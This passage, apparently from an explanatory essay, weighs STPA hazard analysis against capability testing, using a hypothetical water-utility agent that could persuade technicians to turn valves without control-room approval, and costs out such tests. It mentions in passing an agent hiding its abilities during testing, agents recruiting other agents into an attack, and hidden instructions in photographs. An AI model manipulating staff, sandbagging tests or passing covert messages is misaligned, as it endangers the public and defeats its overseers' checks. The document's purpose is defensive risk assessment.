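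If engineers corrected every fault they had seen by then, system A would be safe, but system B would still have about 99 per cent of its original accident rate. A general system used in countless situations may well be more like system B, in which case more incident reports would do little to complete either a capability list or a set of STPA scenarios.

STPA can support the simple rule that the company should not use the agent until somebody can enforce every constraint. But whether the company can enforce its rule about valves depends partly on how good the agent is at getting technicians to break it, which an analyst cannot determine from the drawing.

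### Can the method cope with far more capable AI?

Barrett and colleagues write that it is "an open question" whether their framework applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and that there can be no evidence yet. If such a system were impossible to control, no diagram could show a working control structure. They reply that trying to draw one could still be useful, because it could show designers that they should not build the system. This is a sensible use of the method, but it assumes that analysts would recognise the failure. They might instead underestimate the system and draw a control structure that looks adequate.

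Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic, and their answer depends on how general the AI is:

- For AI with a specific function, engineers can usually identify the hazards and build guards. A guard is a simpler device that checks the AI's behaviour and intervenes if necessary, such as the sensor that closes the mains.
- For general-purpose AI, nobody can give assurance without knowing what people will use it for. Its developer can add only general guards, and organisations that use it should add their own outside the model.
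- For true AGI, they consider it impossible to identify the hazards in advance and infeasible to build guards.

Since they do not expect safeguards to contain an AGI, they look to aligning its goals with people's and making society more resilient. They recommend watching for slow harms as well as sudden ones, so that people can respond early. But they accept that resilience does not directly address irreversible harm, because nobody can recover from it.

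Bloomfield and Rushby also find some reassurance in people's ability to form teams with shared goals. Until AI can do the same, they argue, people can act together to outwit it. OpenAI's agents have since divided up tasks and drawn hundreds of other agents into an attack. This weakens the argument, although it is not clear that the agents shared goals in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense.

Their pessimism about AGI applies at least as much to capability lists, since testers also need some idea of what to look for. But it does not rule out Khlaaf's proposal to assess a general model separately for each use, such as planning the water company's repairs.

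### Choosing the tests from the drawing

STPA and capability tests can complement each other, because STPA's losses and constraints show which abilities matter and the tests show whether the controls are strong enough for the model. Carlucci and colleagues propose that a developer's safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and independence, a constraint that requires both methods.

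For the water company, one entry on a capability list might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | People fall ill from their tap water |
| Hazard | Untreated water can enter the mains |
| Constraint | Technicians turn the six valves only with the control room's approval |
| Ability to test | Getting technicians to turn a valve through written notes |
| Test | Testers tell the agent to get a valve turned without approval, using work orders in a training network |
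| Threshold | One unapproved turn in 3,000 orders |
| Who receives the result | Operations manager |
| Command if the agent reaches the threshold | Replace free-text notes with a menu of approved phrases, then test again |
| When to repeat the test | After a model update, a new tool for the agent or a change in the technicians' rules |

Google DeepMind and the EU code already list harmful manipulation, but a general test of persuasion might not reveal this danger. Technicians are used to following work orders, so the agent need not be eloquent, and a model that scores low on persuasion could still fail the water company's test. The safe level of an ability depends on the controls around it, so a very persuasive model might pass if technicians needed a code from the control room to turn a valve.

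The operations manager uses the test result to correct a process model, the belief that the agent cannot affect the valves. The test also gives the company information about the danger before anyone drinks the water, although that information could be wrong if the agent hid its ability. A company that waited for reports of illness would be sensing only outcomes, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes Ashby's finding that a regulator that does this can regulate only partially.

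Test results can also become part of a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes tools that would update the safety case after each round of design or testing and link every risk to its controls and test results. If a new version of the agent failed the valve test, the company could see which safety claims it had to withdraw.

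### What the combination costs

If each of the 3,000 orders takes a technician 15 minutes, the valve test alone would take 750 hours. Repeating it after monthly model updates would take 9,000 hours a year, or the work of about five full-time technicians. Lee and colleagues warn that developers may change a model without notice, so the company might not know when to repeat the test.

Even a perfect result would also not rule out unapproved turns. If technicians made none in 3,000 orders, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. But if the agent wrote 20,000 orders a year and tried to get a valve turned with each one, a rate below one in 1,000 would still allow up to 20 unapproved turns a year.

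Locks that open only with a code from the control room would probably be cheaper and safer. The company would still have to test whether the agent could obtain a code, but it could test this with a few control-room staff instead of all its technicians. The analysis can therefore reduce testing by showing where a physical limit would be more effective than another thousand trials.

Different organisations also have to do different parts of the work. The developer could test general abilities once and share the results, leaving each customer to test the abilities that matter locally. A small water company might have nobody who could do an STPA or design the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assurance for the most critical electronic systems in aviation typically costs more than developing them. A company that bought an agent to save money is unlikely to spend that much.

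Tests chosen from the drawing would also miss whatever the drawing leaves out. If the analyst had never noticed the box for notes, the company would not have tested it. Developers therefore still need some broad tests that do not depend on any customer's control structure. If one of these tests showed that the agent could hide instructions for other agents in photographs, the water company's analyst would have to add photographs to the drawing and find out which agents read them.
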